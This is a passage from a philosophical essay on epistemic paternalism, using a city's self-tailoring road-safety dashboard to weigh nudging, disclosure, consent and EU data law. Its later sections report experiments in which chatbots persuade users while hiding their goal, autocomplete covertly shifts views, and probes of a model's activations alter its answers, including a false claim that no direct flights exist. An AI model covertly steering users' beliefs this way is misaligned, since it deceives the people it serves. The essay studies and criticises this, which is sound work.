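The scatterplot experiments by Xiong and colleagues support the first premise, although a city could easily overestimate how many of its visitors are biased. In support of the second, *Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) argues that people also overrate their own reasoning, so they see why others should take advice or use reasoning aids but not why they should do so themselves. In a related tendency that psychologists call the bias blind spot, people often think they are less prone to common biases than others are. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested several explanations for it, including that the people who show it most strongly really are less biased. Trying hard to be accurate may not help either. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Esoteric Reliabilism*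 cites evidence that people who care about forming beliefs reliably become overconfident and second-guess rules of thumb that work.

These findings are reasons to help people, but not necessarily to help them silently. The visible aids that Kim and colleagues tested brought readers somewhat closer to Bayes' rule. The defender's best reason for keeping the corrector silent is probably that a visitor who thinks she has no bias won't bother with a visible aid, so open help will miss many of those who need it most.

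Whether the third premise is true depends on how well the system detects bias. It was false in the earlier example, where correcting the flagged visitors increased their average error, but a better detector could make it true.

The fourth premise makes the corrector seem milder than Goldman's judge, who removes evidence altogether, and may even mean that the corrector isn't paternalistic. Joshi (2025), in *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers*, argues that people who summarise a study and stress its main points don't interfere with anyone's inquiry, but that researchers do if they publish only one of two findings so that the public will reach the right conclusion. Joshi thinks it's unclear whether researchers interfere if they mention the other finding in footnote 38. Jackson, however, argues that epistemic paternalism doesn't have to involve withholding evidence.

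The corrector is harder to excuse than a summary because it is designed to change how a particular visitor weighs the evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of interference includes constraining a person's ability to evaluate information as she sees fit, and a page that deliberately counteracts how she evaluates it arguably does that.

### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Even if all the premises are true, a more accurate belief may not justify the means of producing it. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore sets two conditions for justified paternalism. The alignment condition requires that the epistemic reasons for interfering not conflict with our other reasons, such as moral and practical ones. The burden-of-proof condition requires whoever wants to interfere to have evidence that doing so is highly likely to leave the people concerned epistemically better off.

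The corrector might fail the alignment condition if secret tailoring made residents distrust the city's other statistics, or if the city had promised to treat every visitor alike. To meet the burden-of-proof condition, the city would have to measure visitors' beliefs before and after they saw the page. If that condition requires that nobody is made worse off, almost any system that infers bias from clicks will fail it, because some of its guesses will be wrong. On a looser reading, a good average result might be enough, but the detector in the example doesn't produce one.

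### What makes someone epistemically better off

Pritchard explains that Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij judge paternalism by whether it produces true beliefs and prevents false ones. Goldman holds that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good, a view called veritism. A common analogy compares two identical cups of coffee, only one of which came from a reliable machine. Reliable machines matter because they make good coffee, but a good cup is no better for having come from one. Veritists think the same about true beliefs, so they would say that a visitor who reaches the correct 58% is equally well off whether bright colours or careful counting led her there.

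Pritchard replies that knowledge may be worth more than a lucky true belief even if it isn't *epistemically* worth more, for example because it is more useful in practice. A visitor who knows why 58% is the right figure can explain it to a neighbour and notice when new data should change it, but a visitor who believes it because of the colours can't do either. A paternalist who accepts this has a reason to prefer layouts that explain the figure, even when other layouts lead visitors to the same figure.

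The paternalist must also explain why better beliefs justify interference at all. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock considers two answers and argues that neither helps the paternalist. The first is that better beliefs improve people's lives. But then instilling false beliefs would be justified whenever it improved people's lives more, as placebos sometimes do and exaggerated warnings about drugs might. Similarly, if the city values accuracy because well-informed residents drive more carefully, it should exaggerate the limit's success whenever that would make them drive even more carefully.

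The second answer is that better beliefs are valuable for their own sake, but Bullock finds it implausible that this value alone would ever justify interfering with a competent adult. A defender of the corrector could reply that a small benefit can justify a small interference, and that rearranging a page interferes very little. This reply is reasonable for a single visit but weaker if every public website does the same, because a resident may then rarely see a page that nobody has adjusted for her.

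### The irrationality problem

A visitor who believes the correct figure of 58% because the green streets were brighter has a true belief with a poor basis, since brightness isn't evidence about injuries. Philosophers call this the irrationality problem, and it is more serious for nudges that target beliefs than for those that target behaviour. A pension scheme that enrols people by default may rely on their inertia, but they still retire with more money. The corrector's only purpose is to improve beliefs, so the complaint that those beliefs are irrational is harder to dismiss.

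A possible defence of nudging is that people's beliefs would be no more rational without it. Every page emphasises something, so colour and order may also influence a visitor to the standard page. On this view, a nudge is justified if it makes a true belief more likely and doesn't make an irrational one more likely.

The corrector could meet both requirements for a biased visitor, because she was going to miscount the streets anyway. It meets neither for an unbiased visitor, because she would have counted correctly without it. The city can't tell these visitors apart, so it has to judge the policy by its effect on everyone the corrector flags. In the earlier example, most of the flagged visitors were unbiased, so correcting them all left fewer people with the right answer.

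According to Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Neil Levy thinks nudges typically work by giving people reasons, and so rejects the idea that they are usually irrational. On his view, when a trustworthy organisation makes an option the default or displays it prominently, it implicitly recommends that option, and following a good recommendation is rational. Grundmann objects that defaults often work simply because changing them takes effort.

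Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p*, agree with Levy that nudges can provide reasons, but they think the effect is often larger than those reasons justify. They build this into their definition of a doxastic nudge, which is a nudge that targets a belief. Such a nudge meets three conditions:

- It makes someone more likely to hold a belief by changing her circumstances.
- It leaves her in rational control of that belief.
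- Its force as a reason doesn't explain its effect.

Hiring a much-loved actor to read a political advertisement is probably a nudge. The actor's willingness to take part is weak evidence for the advertisement's claims, but the campaign hopes it will persuade people far more than such weak evidence justifies. Showing a friend your new phone is not a nudge, because seeing the phone is ample evidence that you have one.

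Piedrahita and Vermaire add that if nudges worked only as recommendations, they should be no more effective than explicit recommendations. But making organ donation the default has raised registration more than official appeals have. This is better evidence about behaviour than about belief, because Piedrahita and Vermaire also think a default can change what people do without first changing what they believe.

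Even if Levy is right, his account doesn't help the silent corrector much. The city counts all 40 streets equally and has put the green ones first because it thinks the visitor undercounts them. If she treats the green map as a recommendation, she will wrongly think the city considers those streets the most important. The page gives her a reason, but she would reject it if she knew how the city had chosen the map.

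### Can a nudge produce knowledge?

Grundmann accepts that many nudges bypass reasoning, but argues that the beliefs they produce can still be knowledge. In one example, a charismatic party leader has committed murder, and loyal party members ignore overwhelming evidence of his guilt. The court's public relations officer makes him look suspicious by releasing only unflattering pictures of him, and the members come to believe, correctly, that he is guilty.

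On Grundmann's account, the members know the truth Alicia steers them toward if knowledge requires only a method that couldn't easily have led to a false belief, and if Alicia counts as part of that method. She must know the truth, want the members to believe it, and steer them systematically. Grundmann acknowledges that both assumptions about knowledge are controversial, and treats whether Alicia *ought* to steer the members as a separate question.

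Piedrahita and Vermaire find this result hard to accept. They imagine prosecutors who exploit a juror's racism to secure a conviction, but only when the defendant is guilty. The juror's belief is true, and the prosecutors' method reliably produces true beliefs, but it seems wrong to say the juror *knows* the defendant is guilty. The silent corrector would fail even Grundmann's more generous test if it misled most of the people it flagged, because its method could easily have produced a false belief.

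Piedrahita and Vermaire think a different kind of nudge can produce knowledge without these assumptions. An enabling nudge helps people respond to reasons they already have. Suppose Ada introduces a distraction that would stop you from drawing the right conclusion from good evidence, and Zuzu removes it before it misleads you. Zuzu has nudged you, but your belief rests on the evidence. The layout described earlier, with improved and worsened streets side by side, could do the same for a biased visitor. Piedrahita and Vermaire warn that even enabling nudges can be patronising or deprive people of a chance to improve their own reasoning.

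But this defence of emphasis also weakens the case for tailoring, because a side-by-side layout wouldn't mislead unbiased visitors and the city could show it to everybody.

### Correcting one belief can damage another

Joshi argues that a paternalist needs to know much more than the right answer to one question. A fact that misleads someone about one thing may help her discover another, and Joshi calls the losses from withholding such facts epistemic spillovers.

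In Joshi's example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth murdered Green and wants Peacock to believe it. He doesn't tell her that a witness saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening, because he thinks she would give it too much weight. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and Green had recently discovered that Wadsworth was committing insurance fraud. If she had known about the witness, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Mustard understands the murder but doesn't know what else Peacock knows.

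Similarly, a resident might know that a delivery depot opened in her district last spring. If she looked through the 14 streets that got worse, she might notice that most of them lead to the depot. A page that draws her towards the green streets makes her less likely to notice this, even though the table still lists every street.

Emphasis can also create new errors. Suppose a campaigner stresses the green jobs that new climate laws could create, and this persuades a conservative sceptic that humans are causing climate change. The sceptic may also wrongly conclude that the laws will cost almost nothing. Joshi uses this case to show how persuading someone of a truth can also give them a false belief about policy. On the dashboard, a visitor might correctly conclude that injuries fell on most streets, but also assume that the limit has no drawbacks because so much of the display is green.

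Joshi gives two replies to the objection that spillovers could be beneficial. First, people are generally good at seeing where new evidence points, so keeping it from them will more often do harm than good. Second, those who interfere are responsible for the harm they cause, just as an artist who pollutes a lake while painting a beautiful mural is still responsible for the pollution. The first reply is more convincing when someone removes evidence than when a page only makes it less prominent, but the second applies to both.

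Anyone who wants to correct other people's beliefs also has to know what those people believe. Joshi cites research finding that American partisans greatly underestimate how much the other side values free and fair elections, and that people who try hardest to persuade others are especially likely to misjudge their opponents' views. Software might avoid some of these prejudices, but it can still learn little from a record of clicks about what else a visitor knows.

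Courts avoid much of this difficulty because a trial has one central question and the restrictions on jurors are temporary. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, also accepts paternalism in narrow fact-finding but doubts that it works for open-ended inquiry. In Simpson's example, a well-read stranger in a library hides an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a beginner. This may not help, because the beginner may become interested in war photography or colonial architecture, and the book could be a useful starting point. The stranger could instead ask about the beginner's interests. A visitor to the dashboard may likewise want to know which streets need a pedestrian crossing, in which case moving her closer to 58% doesn't help her much.

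### Control over other people's evidence

Even if the city used the corrector well, one could object to the power the city would have over its visitors. In *Epistemic Domination*, Harris defines epistemic domination as the capacity to control the evidence available to someone who has no comparable control in return. It exists even if nobody exercises it, and it comes in degrees. Parents, for example, have a great deal of it over young children, while teachers have less.

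Harris accepts that some epistemic domination is unavoidable, and that well-informed, well-meaning people can use it to benefit others. But people can be harmed just by noticing it. Someone who realises that others control her evidence may no longer know whom to trust, even if they have always been honest with her. A resident who learned that the city had been adjusting her page might stop believing even its accurate figures.

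The objector needs a further premise to show that such power is wrong in itself. One candidate is the republican view in political philosophy that a person isn't free while somebody else can interfere with her at will, however kindly they treat her. People who reject this view can still worry about who will control the dashboard next, because a new mayor would inherit the belief estimates and could easily turn the corrector into an advocate.

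The city also controls what appears on a standard page, but opponents can see that page and answer it, as they could with the poster. Residents can check either a standard or a tailored page against newspapers and what they see for themselves, which limits the city's power. Tailoring still gives the city an additional advantage, because it estimates each visitor's beliefs while she doesn't know how her page differs from her neighbour's.

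Harris's later essay, *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA, describes how authoritarian governments sometimes make unwelcome evidence inconvenient to find rather than banning it outright, which would attract suspicion. The silent corrector has a better aim than these governments, but a government with a worse aim could use the same method.

### Known answers, contested facts and values

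How strong the argument is depends on whether there is a right answer and whether the city knows it.

| Kind of question | Example | Target for the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | On how many of the 40 streets did injuries fall? | 26 |
| Contested fact | On what share of similar streets would injuries fall? | 58% on one analysis, perhaps 45% on another |
| Value question | Is the limit worth keeping? | None that the evidence alone can supply |

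The argument is strongest when the answer is known, because the city can be confident that it is moving people towards the truth. But the city also has the least need to steer anyone silently in these cases, since it can print the number in large type.

When a fact is contested, the correction may be wrong. Suppose the city chose the 40 streets after an unusually bad year, so injuries would probably have fallen afterward anyway. A statistician who allows for this puts the right answer for our visitor at 45%. If the statistician is right, a biased visitor who reaches 42.9% on the standard page is about 2 points off. The corrector would take her to 58.3%, about 13 points off, even though it had identified her bias correctly.

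Experts can't always settle such disputes. Joshi cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, in which experts on geopolitics predicted events no better than lay people. The best forecasters tended to be less certain of their views, so the officials most willing to correct the public may be the least qualified to do so.

The argument's third premise doesn't make sense for a value question, because the corrector has no accurate answer to move visitors towards. If it picks an answer anyway, it becomes an advocate. Values can also influence a page that seems purely factual. A page that helps visitors estimate injuries accurately but puts journey times at the bottom may still push them towards keeping the limit.

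### Expected error as a minimum standard

A designer might look for a rule that at least prevents such systems from making people less accurate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one as part of a framework for AI systems that influence what their users want. Their "epistemic integrity" constraint covers factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. For each such belief *b*, with ℰ measuring its error and 𝔼 standing for an expected value, the system must satisfy

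𝔼[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ)

Under this rule, the error that the system predicts after the next interaction must be no greater than the error now. Because the rule applies to each belief separately, a system can't make someone more accurate about injuries if doing so would make her less accurate about journey times. In principle, this prevents some of the spillovers that concern Joshi, provided the designer knows which beliefs to check.

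The constraint is weak when a visitor starts with a large error. Suppose the error is the distance from 58.3%. A visitor who arrives believing 25% starts with an error of 33.3 points. If she is unbiased and the corrector wrongly pushes her to 73%, her error falls to 14.7 points, so the system meets the constraint. Even an advocate that moved her to 90% would meet it, because her error would be 31.7 points. For a visitor who already believes 58.3%, however, the constraint is extremely strict, because any risk of changing her mind raises her expected error above zero.

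The city could fix part of this by judging the tailored page against the standard page instead of against what visitors believed when they arrived. The flawed corrector would then fail, because the visitors it flags would be more accurate on average if they saw the standard page. Kanwal and Tran use a similar baseline comparison in a separate constraint that limits how far a system may shift people's preferences.

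They also leave important choices open, including how to measure error and which evidence to use as the standard. They exclude moral disagreement and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. The constraint can therefore help when the answer is known, but it can't resolve a dispute between 58% and 45%, and it doesn't apply to the question of whether the limit is worth keeping.

Even with a better baseline, the constraint measures only what people end up believing, so it would allow an accurate corrector to brighten streets in secret. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence wouldn't prevent this either, since it covers only preferences. Another of their constraints depends on whether people would endorse what happened when they look back on it. That might rule out the secret corrector if visitors would object to it, but those who never learn about the tailoring can't take it into account.

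## What disclosure and consent can repair

The city could tell visitors that it tailors the page. A one-line notice would do that, but it would leave out most of what a visitor might want to know. The city could disclose any of four things:

- the tailoring: that the page differs from visitor to visitor
- the estimate: what the system thinks she believes, or how it thinks she is biased
- the aim: what the tailoring is for
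- the comparison: how the page would look to somebody else

Websites often disclose one of these without the others. A shop that prints "recommended for you" discloses the tailoring and nothing else.

How much a disclosure helps depends on which account of manipulation is right. On the hidden-influence account, the visitor has to know about both the tailoring and its aim. Smokers in the example of the bribed health officials saw the pictures on the packets but were wrong about their purpose. On Noggle's trickery account, manipulation depends on whether the influencer is trying to lead someone astray, and a notice doesn't change that intention. On Klenk's carelessness account, a notice that the city's lawyers add at the end doesn't help either, because the system still chooses layouts in the same way.

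| The page discloses | Is the influence still hidden? | Can she protect her reasoning? | Trickery | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tailoring | Yes, if she is wrong about the aim | Hardly | No change | No change |
| The estimate | Yes, if she is wrong about the aim | Yes, if she can tell that it is wrong | No change | Less, if the city shows it to help her see what she missed |
| The aim | No, if she also knows about the tailoring | Partly, by being more critical | No change | No change |
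| The comparison | Yes, if she is wrong about the aim | Yes, if she looks at both pages | No change | Less, for the same reason as the estimate |

### A notice for the dashboard

For a visitor whom the corrector has flagged as overlooking improvements, a notice that disclosed all four might read:

> We arranged this page for you. You have mostly opened streets where injuries rose, so our software flagged you as someone who may be overlooking the streets where they fell. About six in ten of the visitors it flags are not overlooking anything. We put the map of the 26 improved streets first and made it brighter. We want your estimate to match the evidence, whether or not you support the speed limit. Visitors who open mostly improved streets see the other 14 first. You can compare this page with the standard one, which shows all 40 streets in the same colour and in alphabetical order.

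The figure of six in ten comes from the earlier example of a detector that was wrong about most of the people it flagged. A city that had to print that figure would probably improve the detector or switch it off, so the notice could do some good even if few visitors read it. Few would read it, because it is about 100 words long and most people would need more than the twenty seconds they spend on the page. The city would have to decide which of the four disclosures matters most, put it in one sentence at the top, and put the rest behind a link.

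The notice presents the estimate as a guess. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, sketches other ways for a chatbot to do this, such as a background colour that changes with its confidence, a multiple-choice question when it is unsure, or a thought bubble that shows its reasoning about the user. Cox hasn't tested these designs, and proposes them to make people comfortable enough to reveal more about themselves. If a website displays its estimate partly to collect better ones, an honest notice would disclose that aim too.

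### Do labels and warnings weaken an influence?

Most experiments have tested much less informative notices than this one. The simplest is a label saying an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, support rose by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by about 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of nearly two points.

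*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. It is one of some earlier studies that seemed to show that labels work, but it measured only people's ratings of the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their minds.

Telling people about the tailoring itself hasn't helped much more. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 471 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. For three of the four traits tested, people tended to prefer the version that suited them. The researchers found no sign that this preference weakened when they told participants that an AI had written the advertisements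 for different personalities.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tried a more forceful warning in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. Each person rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook, ten of which matched their level of openness to new experience. A pop-up covered five of those ten until the participant closed it. In the later studies, it said that the advertisement seemed to be tailored to them in style, probably through psychological microtargeting. On a five-point scale, matching advertisements scored between 0.15 and 0.22 points higher than the others, and the pop-up lowered their scores by only 0.03 to 0.06. One explanation they offer for the small effect is that some participants took the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Carrella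 and colleagues call the effect practically zero, but they set the limit for a negligible effect at 0.126 points, more than half of the advantage they were trying to remove. The studies also relied on ratings.

Warnings about bias have worked no better with writing assistants. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people wrote short essays while an AI suggested phrases that favoured one side. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about subjects such as fracking or the death penalty. Some learned about the bias before writing and others immediately afterwards, but learning about it at either time did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point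 on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

People may also believe a warning and still decide the tool is worth having. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people read AI-written paragraphs expressing their political opinions. Warnings, such as one that AI tends to make such opinions sound more extreme, didn't reliably lead them to edit the paragraphs more often or to choose their own wording instead.

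### Disclosing the aim

Disclosing the system's goal has had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. The chatbot used facts and evidence to argue for the policy on behalf of a campaign, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label that stayed on screen throughout and said the content was AI-generated. The third saw the same label and, before the conversation, the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

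| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of each group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Yet Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose this same fact since August 2026. The instructions gave people new information, and those who read them argued back more in their own minds and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them.

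The experiment can't show which part of the instructions made the difference. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal may put people off more than learning what the goal is. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices. Participants who saw the instructions were still swayed half as much as those who didn't.

By contrast, there is little sign that explaining a nudge makes it ineffective. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications that compared nudges with and without an explanation. The explained nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage disappeared among studies that included a group without any nudge, and some explanations may have had an effect because they asked people to help the researchers. About 88% of the results concerned defaults,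 such as a box that is already ticked, so they are weak evidence about changes of belief.

The aims may explain the difference. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a sign told customers that a shop wanted to help them make healthy choices, and fruit sold about as well as it did without the sign. Many customers presumably shared that aim, whereas few people want a campaign's chatbot to influence them in secret. If this explanation is right, disclosing the aim should weaken the advocate more than the silent corrector, though nobody has tested this on a display. Disclosing only the tailoring would probably have little effect on either. The investors in *Annie, Are You Okay?* noticed that the AI had tailored its advice, but the advice still influenced them.

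### Knowing about an influence but not its size

A notice that weakens an influence doesn't necessarily make beliefs more accurate. The campaign's chatbot argued with facts and evidence, so some participants may have had good reason to move by 12 points, and those who moved by six may have resisted too much. The policies had no correct rating, so we can't tell from the experiment which group's ratings were more accurate.

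The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed the evidence on such corrections in 1994. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), they report that warning people about a bias sometimes removed it and sometimes led them to adjust too little. In other studies, people adjusted too much. Wilson and Brekke say that to undo an unwanted influence, a person has to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her judgement. A notice can alert her to the influence and perhaps to its direction, but the size is much harder to convey because the same bright map affects people differently.

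In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), people heard words for good or bad character traits and later formed an impression of someone whose behaviour was ambiguous. Their impressions usually leaned towards the words they had heard. When the researchers reminded them of the words first, their impressions leaned the other way, apparently because they had tried to correct for the influence and gone too far.

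In the earlier dashboard example, visitors start at 25% and should reach 58.3%. The corrector flags both the biased visitor, who counts improved streets at half weight, and an unbiased one. Its highlighting doubles the weight each gives those streets. Each visitor could then read the notice and decide how far to discount those streets.

| Response to the notice | Unbiased visitor | Biased visitor |
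|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Halves the weight of improved streets | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Cuts their weight to a quarter | 42.9% | 29.8% |
| Disregards the whole page | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Halving the weight protects an unbiased visitor from the effect of the highlighting, but it also undoes the correction for a biased one. To choose the right response, each visitor would have to know whether she was biased, and if she could tell, she would hardly need the corrector. If every visitor halved the weight, the discount would exactly cancel the highlighting, and each would believe what she would have believed after seeing the standard page. That would be an improvement with the inaccurate detector described earlier, but it would lose the benefit of an accurate one.

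People who over-correct can also dismiss good evidence. A visitor who disregards the page because the city has admitted to adjusting it ends up 33 points from the right answer, further than either visitor would have been without the notice. Disclosing the adjustment could therefore leave visitors worse informed than keeping it secret.

The comparison helps most with this problem. A visitor who can put her page beside the standard one can see how much brighter the city made the green streets. She still can't tell how much the brightness has affected her, but she can make a new estimate from the standard page. The city could also print "26 fell, 14 rose" in the notice, so a visitor who distrusts the layout still has the figures.

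### The publicity test

Under the publicity test, an influence is suspect if whoever is behind it would be unwilling to reveal it. Thaler and Sunstein took a version of the test from the philosopher John Rawls and applied it to government nudges. AI companies have since adopted related rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that "something has likely gone wrong".

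OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. The Spec's examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which describes the advocate well. But the advocate's agenda belongs to a campaign, so the rule doesn't obviously apply. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an OpenAI model argued for a campaign's policy under instructions to conceal that it was doing so.

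The test is useful because the advocate's honest notice would be embarrassing: "You seem to be a parent, so we put the school streets first. Parents usually come round when they see them." Participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable than did those who saw only the AI label, and they supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Campaigns therefore have reason to avoid such notices, because a candid campaign faces disapproval that a secretive rival escapes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a sponsor could misreport its purpose.

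Someone can manipulate people openly and still pass the hidden-influence test. Suppose a road-safety charity announces on its home page that its software works out what frightens each visitor and shows them that first. It explains the method to anyone who asks. A father who is anxious about his daughter's walk to school sees the worst collision near her route every time he visits, although the charity knows that the street is unusual. He has read the announcement, but he still comes to think that the area is far more dangerous than it is. The charity has hidden nothing, so it has not manipulated him on the hidden-influence account, but it has on Noggle's, because it deliberately drew his attention to something it knew was unrepresentative.

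Innocent influence can also fail the test. A teacher who gives a nervous pupil an easy question first may not want to tell him why. Unwillingness to disclose is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

Someone can be willing to disclose an influence even when disclosure could stop it from working. In the case of the silent corrector, the city might happily tell a newspaper that it helps residents overcome their biases. But if visitors then discount whatever the page highlights, the corrector stops working. It may therefore fail Breakey's sunlight test even though the city has nothing to be ashamed of.

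### Agreeing in advance

Consent lets a visitor decide before the influence starts. Someone who knows she dwells on bad news could ask the city to emphasise whatever she tends to overlook. The corrector would then no longer be paternalistic. She wouldn't have to know which streets the page had brightened on a particular day, just as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

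A reader can consent to an aim, a method, a list of subjects, a time limit and a known error rate. Her consent doesn't cover a new mayor raising the target from 58% to 70%, or a system using the same clicks to estimate her views on immigration. Consent also doesn't make the system's estimate correct. If the system wrongly flags her, the page misleads her just as it would have without her consent, though she has less reason to complain if the city told her the error rate.

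Many visitors who tick a box agreeing to "a page arranged for you" will not have agreed to let the city work out what they think. Carrella and colleagues cite evidence that people find personalised content more acceptable than the collection of personal data it requires. Visitors who think they have no bias will also tend to refuse consent, just as they tend to refuse visible aids.

### Inferred beliefs under European law

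Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent to the processing for a specified purpose.

In case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that this protection extends to what someone can deduce from other data. Lithuanian law required certain people in publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Some declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, and readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing these names counts as processing sensitive data.

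By the same reasoning, clicks on a list of streets could become sensitive once a system uses them to infer political opinions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. So if the city wrongly records an unbiased visitor as an opponent of its traffic policy, that visitor may have the same protection as a real opponent.

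It is less clear whether an opinion about a speed limit is political. A guess that injuries fall on 30% of streets is a belief about a fact, and probably neither a political opinion nor a philosophical belief. A note that a resident "suspects that the council exaggerates its successes" comes closer to a political opinion, especially in a city where the parties disagree about the limit. If Article 9 does apply and the city relies on explicit consent, it has to tell visitors what it infers and why, so it couldn't run the silent corrector without disclosing it. The city could instead look for a law that permits the processing in the public interest.

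A city will also find it harder than a shop to obtain valid consent. According to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when there is a clear imbalance of power, for example when a public authority is asking. The city would have a stronger case that consent was freely given if visitors who refused got a standard page just as complete and easy to use. Visitors who consent must also be able to withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it.

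A separate regulation on political advertising, 2024/900, is stricter. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and explain the main reasons why a recipient was selected. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend it for that reason as a model for persuasive chatbots, which it doesn't currently govern. For online advertisements, it also forbids targeting based on profiles that use the kinds of data listed in Article 9, even with the recipient's consent. A campaign that paid to show the advocate's tailored messages as advertisements therefore couldn't make such targeting lawful by asking recipients to tick a consent box.

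The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal sensitive facts directly, removing most inferred beliefs from its protection. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal but added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. A dashboard built to estimate political opinions could hardly rely on that exception, because it would collect such data on purpose.

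## What user override can and cannot do

A visitor who consents to tailoring does so before seeing its effects. An override lets her inspect the tailoring, change it or switch it off while she uses the page. The speed-limit dashboard could offer four such controls.

| Control | What the visitor can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Return to the standard page | She has to know about the tailoring and want it to stop |
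| Correction | Change or delete the system's estimate of what she believes | She may be wrong about her own bias |
| Choice of aim | Ask for accuracy, for example, instead of whatever holds her attention | The city decides which aims to offer |
| Comparison | See the tailored and standard pages side by side | It takes time, and she may just prefer the page that suits her |

Users can correct an estimate of their prior more reliably than an estimate of their bias. A visitor knows better than any software what share of streets she expected to improve, so she can correct a page that shows 30% when she had expected 50%. She can judge much less reliably whether she gives improved streets too little weight, because people tend not to notice their own biases. The open assistant asks for her prior, which leaves little room for error, whereas the silent corrector acts on an estimate of her bias that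 she can't easily check.

The value of a correction also depends on the system's aim. If a visitor tells the advocate that she is a shopkeeper, not a parent, the campaign can use her answer to pick a more persuasive fact. She would do better to switch off the tailoring or choose another aim, though the standard page could also be slanted.

### TalkTuner and later designs

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot that shows users its internal estimate of them and lets them change it. A panel beside the conversation lists the user's likely age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence between 0 and 100%. The user can click an arrow to fix an attribute, such as "male", at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

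The estimates come from the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in the voices of invented users, such as teenagers or college graduates. They used these to train linear probes, simple formulas that turn activations into a probability that the user belongs to a certain group:

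p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here x is the activations, θ is the probe's learned weights, and σ is a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations set aside for testing.

To change an estimate, the program adds a multiple of a similar set of weights to the activations just before the model answers. This changes the answer as well as the label in the panel. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

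Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, TalkTuner's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the estimates were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), so women would have had more to correct. Correcting an estimate can also be unpleasant. One participant pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to tell the chatbot that she is poor.

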